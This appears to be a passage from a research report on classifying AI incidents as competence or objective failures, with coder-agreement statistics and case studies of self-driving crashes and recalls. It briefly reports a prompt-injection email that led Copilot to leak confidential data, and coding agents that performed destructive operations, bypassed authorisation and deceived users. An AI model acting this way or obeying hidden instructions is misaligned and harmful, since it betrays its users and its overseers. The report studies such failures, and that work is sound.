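An investigator can test an explanation directly by rerunning the task many times with the same model version and settings, adding one sentence that says the database is live. If the agent now leaves the database alone, it probably lacked that information the first time, which points to a competence failure. If it understands the sentence and deletes the database anyway, that points to an objective failure. These tests require access to the system, which outsiders rarely have.

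Public information is often not enough to tell a competence failure from an objective failure. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or had recognised them and complied. The procedure would set this case aside as an attack, but an investigator of an ordinary accident would lack the same information.

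If an investigation begins several months after an accident, the decisive log may also no longer exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing.

### A precedent in control engineering

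Engineers have sorted accidents in a similar way for decades. *Out of control* (2003), a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains why industrial control systems fail. Its analysis of incidents dates from the first edition in 1995. The analysts sorted each incident by the stage of the system's life at which the main fault arose.

Two trade reports, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* and *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, give the same results for 34 incidents. The last column below converts the rounded percentages back into whole numbers of incidents.

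| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specification was the most common primary cause, but it did not account for most of the incidents. The percentages are weak evidence about AI because the incidents were few and all happened before 1995. The method is more useful as a precedent, because it shows that investigators can separate faults in what a system was told to do from faults in how well people built or ran it.

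O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the process-safety book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a fault of the first sort in a system without AI. A site's firefighting water supply was normally at high pressure, and an alarm was meant to sound if the pressure fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. The instrument could detect low pressure, as its designers had specified, but they wanted it to detect that water was unavailable. A more accurate pressure gauge would not have triggered the alarm either, so by the working test this is an objective failure.

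The categories do not match exactly. An HSE "specification" fault could be a missing requirement that leaves a system unable to cope with some condition, and that may be closer to a competence failure. Control engineers also have an advantage over AI investigators because they can usually compare the machine with its specification, while a system that learns from data may acquire a goal that nobody wrote down.

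HSE also recognised that an accident can have more than one cause. According to FMLink, the guide lists both primary and secondary causes for 22 of its incidents. In separate guidance on human error, HSE warns that an error can be hard to place in a single category and may have a combination of underlying causes. The "mixed" label here is for similar cases.

### Are objective failures just human incompetence?

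Someone might object that every objective failure is really a competence failure by people, because more careful designers would have chosen better. People chose minutes of use as the reward for the tutoring program and decided that water pressure was a good enough sign of water.

The labels describe the system because they are meant to indicate what would have to change. Facebook needed a better translator, whereas the firefighting system needed to measure something else. Human error is often involved too, since people chose to release translation software that could not handle an Arabic greeting. But if human error counted, nearly every incident would be a competence failure and the category would be useless for sorting.

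Some objective failures also involve no incompetence. The company that sells the tutoring program may have known that minutes of use were a poor measure of learning and chosen them because they brought in money.

The objection does matter when courts or regulators assign responsibility. Calling an incident an objective failure of the system does not excuse the people who set the objective, and the incident record should name them.

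### Do the labels hide organisational causes?

A more serious objection is that a single technical label draws attention away from the organisation that used the system. In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) include this case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They describe the system's mistake as ordinary and attribute the severity of the outcome to the procedure around it, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. But they assign each incident only the cause closest to the harm, so their totals count this one as a reliability failure and leave out the missing check.

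The six-step procedure would give the same result. A better detector would have recognised the crisps, so the incident is a competence failure. It is not mixed, because the missing check was not a second goal that the system pursued.

The best reply is to record organisational causes separately. Aviation investigators already do something like this with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision and the wider organisation. Ezell and colleagues cite it as a model. For AI incidents, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping records of safeguards, oversight arrangements, approvals and changes made after deployment. With those records, an investigator could label the school's detector a competence failure and add that the school had no human check.

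This only partly answers the objection. Anyone who counts the labels will probably drop the extra field, and a chart full of competence failures will look like a reason to buy better detectors. In the Baltimore case, having someone look at the image first might have been cheaper and just as effective. The working test identifies a change to the system that would have prevented the harm, but it cannot show that this change was the best one.

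### How well coders agree

If two people follow the procedure independently and often choose different labels, a count of those labels means little. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 incidents, and each calls 80 of them competence failures and 20 objective failures. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, that is only 16 more than chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

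Several published agreement figures for AI incidents concern judgements other than cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 social media posts for evidence of scheming. The experts' weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.70. The best language model reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus. This doesn't show that the model was more reliable than a person, because the consensus was mostly an average of two scores, which tends to be steadier than either score alone, and the researchers picked the model as the best of nine on the same posts.

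In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) report that two researchers each read 100 incidents and decided only whether each had happened at work. The researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.79. A language model's agreement with their consensus was lower, at 0.66, but rose to 0.85 after the team revised the model's instructions. The team tested the revised instructions on the same 100 incidents that had exposed the model's errors, so the model may do less well on new ones.

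The available reliability figure for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker concerns severity. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

Other studies come closer to the question of cause. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also asked a model whether each incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait, such as being practical instead of imaginative. This resembles the working test, although a trait is not a goal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) classifies conflicts between programmers and their coding agents, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies mistakes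 AI agents make in long tasks. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) concerns failures in the services that run AI models for customers.

| Study | What the coders decided | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Cause closest to the harm, in 150 public incidents | Two researchers | Alpha 0.67 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether a model had correctly linked system traits to 100 incidents | Two researchers | Kappa 0.87 |
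| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Why an agent and its user came into conflict | Two people | 65% identical |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | Broad family of an agent's mistake | Two models | Kappa 0.66 |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | Narrowest category of the same mistakes | Two models | Kappa 0.30 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Which of four root causes applied, in 31 incidents | Engineers' first and second labels | Kappa 0.89 |
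| *HiL-Bench* | Whether an agent failed in tool use, logic or its objective | One model, run repeatedly | Kappa 0.93 |

None of these figures measures agreement on whether an incident was a competence failure or an objective failure. For public records, the closest figure comes from Jiao and colleagues, who used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. By convention, an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions, so they treat their findings about causes as provisional. The distinction between improper and malicious use was among those their coders disagreed on most. Even the first step of the procedure, setting misuse aside, may therefore be unreliable.

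The higher figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. HiL-Bench has the categories closest to competence and objective, but its kappa shows only that one model tends to repeat its own answers, which could all be wrong. In the workplace study, researchers checked answers that a model had already given, and people may accept a plausible answer they would not have reached themselves. The engineers classified faults by where they arose (infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations), which is probably easier to establish than what a system was pursuing.

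A clear rule can also produce agreement without identifying a cause. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classifies invented legal citations as a safety and compliance failure because they occurred in a high-stakes setting that lacked a check. Coders could apply that rule consistently without knowing why the model invented the citations.

Broad labels seem to improve agreement. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agreement between the two models fell by more than half when they moved from families of mistakes to the narrowest categories. This favours four labels over the dozens of technical causes in GMF. But the coding-agent study suggests that cause is hard to judge even with a transcript, since it was among the labels on which both people and models agreed least. The study's figure of 65% agreement on cause is a strict measure, because coders could choose several causes and only identical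 choices counted.

Coders can disagree without either of them making an error. Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies for that reason. One coder may judge the tutoring program by the school's goal and another by the company's. Agreeing on which goal to use, and whose it is, before anyone chooses a label should remove disagreements of this kind, leaving those that come from poor evidence.

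Labelling errors matter most when one kind of failure is much rarer than the other. Suppose that 10 of 100 incidents are objective failures and 90 are competence failures, and that coders mislabel one in five of each. They would label 26 incidents as objective failures, but 18 of those would be competence failures. The reported share of objective failures would be 26%, more than two and a half times the true share of 10%, even though the coders labelled 80% of the incidents correctly.

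## What do existing counts show, and why do they disagree?

Nobody has published a count of competence failures and objective failures. Five counts come close, and all five draw on the AIID, but the share of incidents that a reader might take for objective failures varies between them from under 1% to 84%.

CSET's coders produced the oldest count by labelling about 100 early incidents. Expert annotators produced another with the GMF taxonomy. Simon Mylius used a language model to sort 988 incidents into the risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gave the figures on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues looked for mismatches between AI systems and the people who worked with them.

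| Count | Sample | Coder | Main results | What the key label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy | About 100 early incidents | People at CSET | Specification 45, robustness 35, assurance 16, unclear 22 | "Specification": behaviour that departed from what the designer or operator truly intended |
| GMF taxonomy | 188 incidents as of 2024 | Expert annotators | Generalisation failure: 68 known, 24 potential | "Generalisation failure": performance that did not carry over to new cases |
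| MIT taxonomy | 988 incidents | A language model | Lack of capability or robustness 253; AI pursuing its own goals, at most 8 | "Own goals": acting against human goals or values, for example through reward hacking |
| Hoffmann | Random 200 incidents | The author | AI failures 89; harm by design or misuse, impossible to tell which, 48 | "AI failures": errors, malfunctions, declining performance or biased output |
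| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | 214 workplace incidents up to November 2025 | A language model, which two researchers checked on samples | Misaligned traits in 179 (84%) | "Misaligned": showing a trait, such as being basic, when workers wanted the opposite |

In the CSET, GMF and Hoffmann counts, one incident can carry several labels, so the results do not add up to the size of the sample.

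### What the early coders meant by "specification"

CSET's count of 45 specification incidents is hard to translate into a count of objective failures, or into any other scheme, because the coders seem to have followed a narrower rule that the published definitions do not include. Read literally, CSET's definition of a specification incident covers almost every accident, since a system that surprises everyone responsible for it has almost certainly departed from their intentions. But according to the AI Incident Database, the coders classed 72 incidents in the same set as accidents, in which harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way, and at least 27 of those did not get the specification label.

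Overlapping labels also make the counts harder to interpret. The four totals add up to 118 labels. If no incident labeled "unclear" had another label, the remaining 78 or so incidents shared 96 labels, so some of them combined specification with robustness or assurance. These might be mixed failures, but the totals do not show how many there were.

GMF's leading label, generalisation failure, can also cover both kinds of failure. Even if all 68 known cases were competence failures, they would make up only 36% of the 188 incidents. Other common labels describe the circumstances of a failure more than its cause. The annotators marked "unsafe exposure or access" as known in 47 incidents and "lack of transparency" in 42.

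The counts also depend on the kinds of system in the sample. The AI Incident Database lists autonomous driving as the known goal in 37 of the GMF incidents, face recognition in 24 and chatbots in 18. Systems that interpret camera images often fail when the light, the weather or the people in front of them differ from the training data. A sample with more chatbots and fewer cars would probably have produced fewer generalisation failures.

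### Why the MIT count finds almost no wrong goals

The language model put 283 of the 988 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, 261 under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", 219 under discrimination and toxicity, 109 under misinformation, and 76 under privacy and security. It put 253 of the 261 system failures in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", leaving 8 for the other four subdomains: AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems. Even if all 8 concerned an AI pursuing its own goals, they would be 0.8% of the 988 incidents.

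Objective failures may be more common than this suggests. The subdomain's full name, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", suggests something close to a rebellious machine. Its definition is milder and mentions reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, so a shopping site's algorithm that promotes whatever sells, including quack cures, could qualify. But each incident gets only one subdomain, and "false or misleading information" is the more obvious category for quack cures.

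Competence failures can also be filed under other categories. A face-recognition system that works badly for one ethnic group could go under "unequal performance across groups", which belongs to the discrimination domain. The 253 incidents are therefore not a full count of competence failures either, but only those that did not fit a more specific category.

Another part of the MIT scheme suggests that the subdomains could miss many objective failures. The model also classified each incident by whether its main cause was an AI, a human or something else, and by whether the outcome was "intentional", which the scheme defines as an expected result of pursuing a goal. It classified 699 incidents as mainly caused by an AI and 416 as intentional. Only 289 incidents had a main cause other than an AI, so at least 127 must have been both intentional and mainly caused by an AI, compared with the 8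 in the subdomain count. Some of these may be objective failures. Others may be integration harms, or misuse that the model attributed to the AI instead of the person using it. The published totals do not separate them.

### Errors, bias and side effects in a random sample

Only Hoffmann drew her sample at random, so hers is the only one of the five for which ordinary sampling error is very informative. AI failures occurred in 89 of her sampled incidents, or 45%, so the share in the whole database at that time was probably between 38% and 51%. Hoffmann infers that people keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve.

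The MIT figure for lack of capability or robustness is 253 incidents, or 26%, much lower than Hoffmann's 45%. Most of the gap could come from how the two schemes classify bias and misinformation. Hoffmann counts a biased or false output as an AI failure, while the MIT scheme has separate domains for discrimination and misinformation. Adding every incident in those two domains would raise the MIT figure to 59%. Hoffmann's figure lies between 26% and 59%, which is consistent with only some of the incidents in those domains involving a malfunction.

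Three of her six mechanisms cover intended harm (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems), and three cover unintended harm (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm). None corresponds to objective failures, so such failures are probably scattered across several mechanisms.

Some of them are probably among the AI failures. Hoffmann's examples include LinkedIn's search algorithm, which apparently favoured men's profiles over women's. If the algorithm had learned from what users clicked on, a version that predicted clicks more accurately could have favoured men just as much, so this would be an objective failure under the working test. If the algorithm simply handled women's profiles badly, it was a competence failure.

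Others may be among the integration harms. An audit of Amazon's shop found that searches for popular vaccine terms ranked products with misinformation above accurate ones. Hoffmann treats this as a side effect of algorithms that worked normally, because they were meant to promote popular and relevant products. But popularity is a proxy for what Amazon wanted to show its customers. If Amazon did not want to steer them towards false medical claims, its algorithm worked as designed but had the wrong objective.

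Starbucks' scheduling software is a clearer example of integration harm. It matched shifts to the predicted number of customers, which saved the company money but gave staff short notice and hours that varied widely from week to week. Starbucks seems to have got what it wanted, and the harm fell on people whose needs the company had not considered. Hoffmann assumed harm was unintended when the evidence about intent was unclear, so this category may also include some deliberate decisions to accept such harm.

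Failures of human oversight often contain a competence failure as well. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test that people took for British visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on their list. Better software would have prevented much of this, and so would reviewers who questioned such an implausible result.

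### How the workplace study arrives at 84%

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it performed a task with traits that differed from those workers would have preferred. They used twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, fast or explainable, and basic or precise. Their method had four steps:

1. GPT-5 read 1,256 incidents and picked out 286 in which a worker or an organisation used AI to assist with, automate or manage a job task. Its instructions excluded malicious uses and incidents that affected only customers or the public.
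2. The team surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 computer-based tasks, such as drafting a legal case. For each task they knew well, the participants rated which trait in each pair an AI system should have.
3. The language model matched incidents to tasks. It found 214 incidents that involved at least one of the surveyed tasks, and 482 "task occurrences" in all, because one incident can involve several tasks.
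4. For each task occurrence, the model judged whether the system had shown the opposite of a trait that workers preferred, and whether the incident would still have happened without that behaviour. If the answers were yes and no, the task occurrence counted as misaligned.

An incident counted if any of its tasks showed at least one misaligned trait. By this rule, 179 of 214 incidents (83.6%) counted, although the paper also gives the figure as 83.4%.

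An incident had many chances to qualify because there were twelve pairs of traits and often more than one task. More than half of the incidents had at least three misaligned traits. A high total was therefore likely, and it does not identify each incident's main cause.

In the most common mismatch, 58.8% of the misaligned task occurrences, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". The instructions to the model describe a basic system as fast and simple even if less perfect, and a precise one as highly skilled. This mismatch is also the least informative, because almost any mistake makes a system less perfect and is one a highly skilled system would have avoided. These cases look mostly like competence failures, despite the word "misaligned" in the study's headline.

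The next most common mismatches involved systems that were too simple when workers wanted insight (26.9%) and systems that treated everyone alike when workers wanted them to adapt to the individual (24.1%). No incident involved a system that was too explainable or too warm for its task.

#### Differences between sectors and years

The share of incidents with a misaligned trait was 97% in legal work, 90% in engineering, 89% in creative work and education, and 81% in data analysis. These shares are all high, but the traits behind them differ more from sector to sector. In legal work, the typical system was imaginative when lawyers wanted it to be practical, usually because it had made up references. In education, it was too routine. In human resources, it was fast and definitive when staff wanted decisions they could understand and challenge.

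The human resources incidents include one of the better candidates for an objective failure. Amazon's system for managing Flex delivery drivers dismissed people mainly for poor punctuality, and penalised them for delays caused by traffic, bad weather or complicated routes. Punctuality was a proxy for good work, and a system that applied this measure more efficiently would have dismissed many of the same people.

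Whether this was an objective failure for Amazon depends on what the company wanted. The study quotes an engineer who said people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage". If that was the company's view, the harm to drivers was an integration harm. The study gives this case the same label as a chatbot that invents a legal reference, although the remedies have little in common.

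Misaligned task incidents outnumbered the rest throughout 2014 to 2025. Over the same period, incidents with systems that were too fast became less common, while those with systems that were too imaginative increased after 2022. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute the increase to generative AI. They combined 2014 to 2020 into one data point because the counts for those years were so small.

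This trend may reflect a change in technology more than a change in the kind of failure. When a chatbot invents a court case and an older program misreads a form, both may be competence failures, even though only the invented case looks imaginative.

#### Where workers and developers wanted different things

The study's second stage comes closer to separating competence failures from objective failures. For each of the 378 misaligned task occurrences, the team checked whether the surveyed developers had also preferred the trait that workers did not want. Developers had preferred it in 293 cases, and the team attributed these to developers' design choices. The paper gives this share as 74%, but 293 of 378 is 78%. In the other 85 cases, workers and developers wanted the same trait, but the system did not show it.

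Those 85 cases look like competence failures, because everyone agreed on what the system should do and it did something else. The 293 are harder to interpret. If developers wanted a fast system and workers needed an explainable one, the developers may have built the wrong objective into it. But the developers and workers surveyed may not have built or used any of the systems in the incidents. And a developer who says in a survey that they prefer speed to precision still doesn't want a system to give wrong answers.

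De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their "would it still have happened?" question cannot establish cause the way an experiment could. They also warn that news coverage may miss some traits. Over-polite systems caused almost no workplace incidents in their data, but the researchers point to severe harm from overly agreeable chatbots in mental health.

### One incident under different schemes

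Incident 30 in the AI Incident Database illustrates the effect of these definitions. Tesla tried to build 2,500 Model 3 cars a week with heavily automated factories. It fell short by 500 cars a week and had to borrow employees from Panasonic to help assemble batteries by hand.

The language model that applied the MIT taxonomy classified the incident as "lack of capability or robustness", with an AI as the main cause and an unintentional outcome. On this reading, the robots were not good enough at building cars.

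CSET's coders reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they applied their second taxonomy. In their note, they attributed the delay and the financial loss to a "misallocation of resources" by management and found no link to the robots' performance. CSET's later framework, on which Hoffmann's work builds, requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, so without one this case would not count as AI harm.

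Coders using CSET's first taxonomy had classed the same event as an accident. It would also fit the definition of a specification failure, since Tesla did not intend its robots to slow production. The workplace study would probably have left it out, because that study covered computer-based tasks, not factory assembly.

The reports support more than one of these readings. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "excessive automation" was his mistake, which agrees with CSET's note. But he also described a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, and Tesla would have met the target if its robots had assembled cars reliably. Under the working test, the most likely label is a competence failure graded "potential", and management's decision to automate so much belongs in a separate field for organisational causes. The CSET and MIT classifications differ mainly in whether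 they treat that decision or the robots' performance as the cause.

### Newer counts of generative AI and agents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar public collection called AIAAIC. Two people labelled each incident with every failure mode that had contributed to it. The results, with overlaps, were as follows:

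- 301 incidents involved the way people used the system, including 198 with malicious use and 80 with undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI output as human work.
- 118 involved development and evaluation, including 56 with hallucination, where a system states something false as if it were fact.
- 112 involved design, including 86 with problems in how developers collected and used data.
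- 9 involved the system's release.

Malicious use was a factor in 40% of these incidents, but only 4 of about 100 in CSET's sample of early incidents were "deliberate or expected". The two samples use different definitions, but they also cover different technology, and anyone can use an image or voice generator to impersonate someone. Even within Li and colleagues' sample, failure modes varied greatly by type of output. Hallucination was prevalent among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, audio and video.

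This affects any estimate of the share of competence failures. As misuse makes up more of a database, the share of every other category falls, even if the number of incidents in it stays the same. For example, removing the 283 incidents in the MIT scheme's domain for malicious actors and misuse raises the share of incidents with a lack of capability or robustness from 26% to 36%. A fair comparison of two databases requires removing misuse incidents first.

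Li and colleagues have no category for a wrong objective. They began with an earlier list of engineering failures and added failure modes related to use because so many incidents required them. Their hallucination category does not separate competence failures from objective failures, since a model may invent a fact because it lacks knowledge or because its training rewarded confident answers. When the facts of an incident were unclear, they coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the advice was wrong.

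A count of failures by coding agents gives a very different impression. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 reports that users posted on GitHub. Language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary, well-meant use. The most common problems were broken constraints, destructive operations, bypassed authorisation and deception. The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity.

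The way incidents were selected partly explains why that list seems to describe agents with the wrong objectives. The reviewers discarded ordinary bugs that had no effect on operations, which would have included many plain competence failures. The labels also record what an agent did, not why. For example, one developer asked an agent to set up cloud storage for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database without checking how much data there was, and six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 instead of roughly $30. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to the agent's lack of cost awareness, which would make it a competence failure.

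*The Agent Incident Registry* shows how much the share of records in a category can depend on where the compilers looked. Of its 487 records, 92 are safety failures that no attacker triggered. Most of the rest are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and these rarely involve actual harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm. When the compilers excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the figure rose to 40%. They therefore warn against reading any of these shares as a measure of risk.

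Engineers' own records have better evidence about causes, but their categories follow the parts of the system. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents with documented root causes in products that combine several AI components. Two researchers traced 38 to information retrieval, 31 to text generation, 29 to tool use, and 28 to coordination between components. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* divides 156 serious incidents among infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Neither scheme has a separate category for an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

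## Which failures appear in driving, medicine and law?

Investigators and researchers have studied a few AI failures in much more detail than press reports provide. Crash investigators have read a car's logs second by second, and medical researchers have compared an algorithm's scores with thousands of patients' records. The working test is more conclusive for these cases than for most database entries, although some remain hard to label.

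### The 2018 Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash.

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

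Two rules then delayed the response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the software was to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The software followed both rules, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph at best.

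By the working test, this was a competence failure. Software that tracked the woman properly would have had more than five seconds to slow down, and the emergency rules would never have applied. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Its unstable classification was therefore the decisive fault, even though the NTSB reported that the design did not take jaywalkers into account. The logs are detailed enough to grade the label "known".

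The label leaves out the roles of the operator and the company. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

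### The 2023 Cruise dragging case

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After she fell, most of her body was out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the car then pursued its "prescribed goal" of pulling over to the kerb, at 7.7 mph, instead of making an emergency stop.

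This case shows how the choice of goal can change the result of the working test. If the goal was to reach the kerb, a car better at doing so would have dragged the woman at least as far, and the incident would be an objective failure. But pulling over was only one step in a set of instructions that depended on the type of collision. A car that followed the whole set better would have recognised a frontal impact and stayed where it was. The test should use the whole set, because almost any error can look like skilled pursuit of some intermediate step.

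The dragging was therefore a competence failure, but "potential" is a safer grade than "known". The design may also have been at fault, since a rule against moving after a tracked pedestrian disappears might have protected the woman even though the car misread the collision. The public evidence is also incomplete. Koopman (2024) had to analyse the case from a redacted version of the technical report.

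An early record of this incident could have missed the failure. According to Cruise, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits, it alleged that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the incident. A record that omitted the dragging would have described only the first impact, which the car could not have predicted.

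### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has recalled its robotaxis several times, usually by updating their software. It must report each recall to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a form that has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo gave no cause in that field in any of the four filings discussed below, but its descriptions of the defects contain some clues.

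The filings also give the number of vehicles recalled, not the number of failures. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a single event can lead to a recall of thousands of cars.

#### Gates and chains

The first filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 1,212 vehicles. It lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how its software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

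The collisions are undetermined because Waymo's wording is consistent with several explanations. The cars may have failed to see the chain, or seen it and misjudged what it was, and either would be a competence failure. They may also have seen the chain and followed a bad rule.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children might still have been crossing. No collisions resulted, but the company knew of 12 traffic citations.

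NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually specific explanation of a failure in Waymo's cars. Waymo had designed the cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. This software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

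The cars had detected the buses, so this was not simply a perception failure. They were following a rule to keep out of a bus's way, which was sensible in general but should have given way to the duty to stay stopped. Waymo responded by changing which rule took priority. A car that was better at keeping out of a bus's way might have driven past just as often, which makes this partly an objective failure. But the rule had existed before August without causing this behaviour, and if the new predictions were wrong, better ones would have prevented some of the violations. The most likely label is a mixed failure, graded "potential".

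Later events make even that label less certain. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations it was looking into happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If the order of the two rules had been the whole problem, changing it should have stopped the violations, so either the change was incomplete or the later violations had another cause.

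#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and kept its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix.

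Here too the car detected the hazard but responded badly. Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which might mean that the software weighed the flood against the danger of stopping in fast traffic. If so, the fault lay in how it valued those two risks, which would make this an objective failure. The car may also have underestimated the flood's depth. The incident is undetermined because the car's depth estimate is not available.

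#### Freeway construction zones

The fourth filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and at least two sets of events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo stated that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, so these were competence failures. The company's own finding justifies the grade "known".

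On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to Waymo, the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault would be an objective failure, because the cars had the wrong priorities, and the second would be a competence failure. Waymo's remedy improved how the cars recognised construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. "Mixed failure, potential" is a reasonable label for the seven cars as a group, but the filing does not show which fault affected which car.

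### The November 2026 freeway pause

Waymo finished installing that remedy by the end of June, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recorded eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country.

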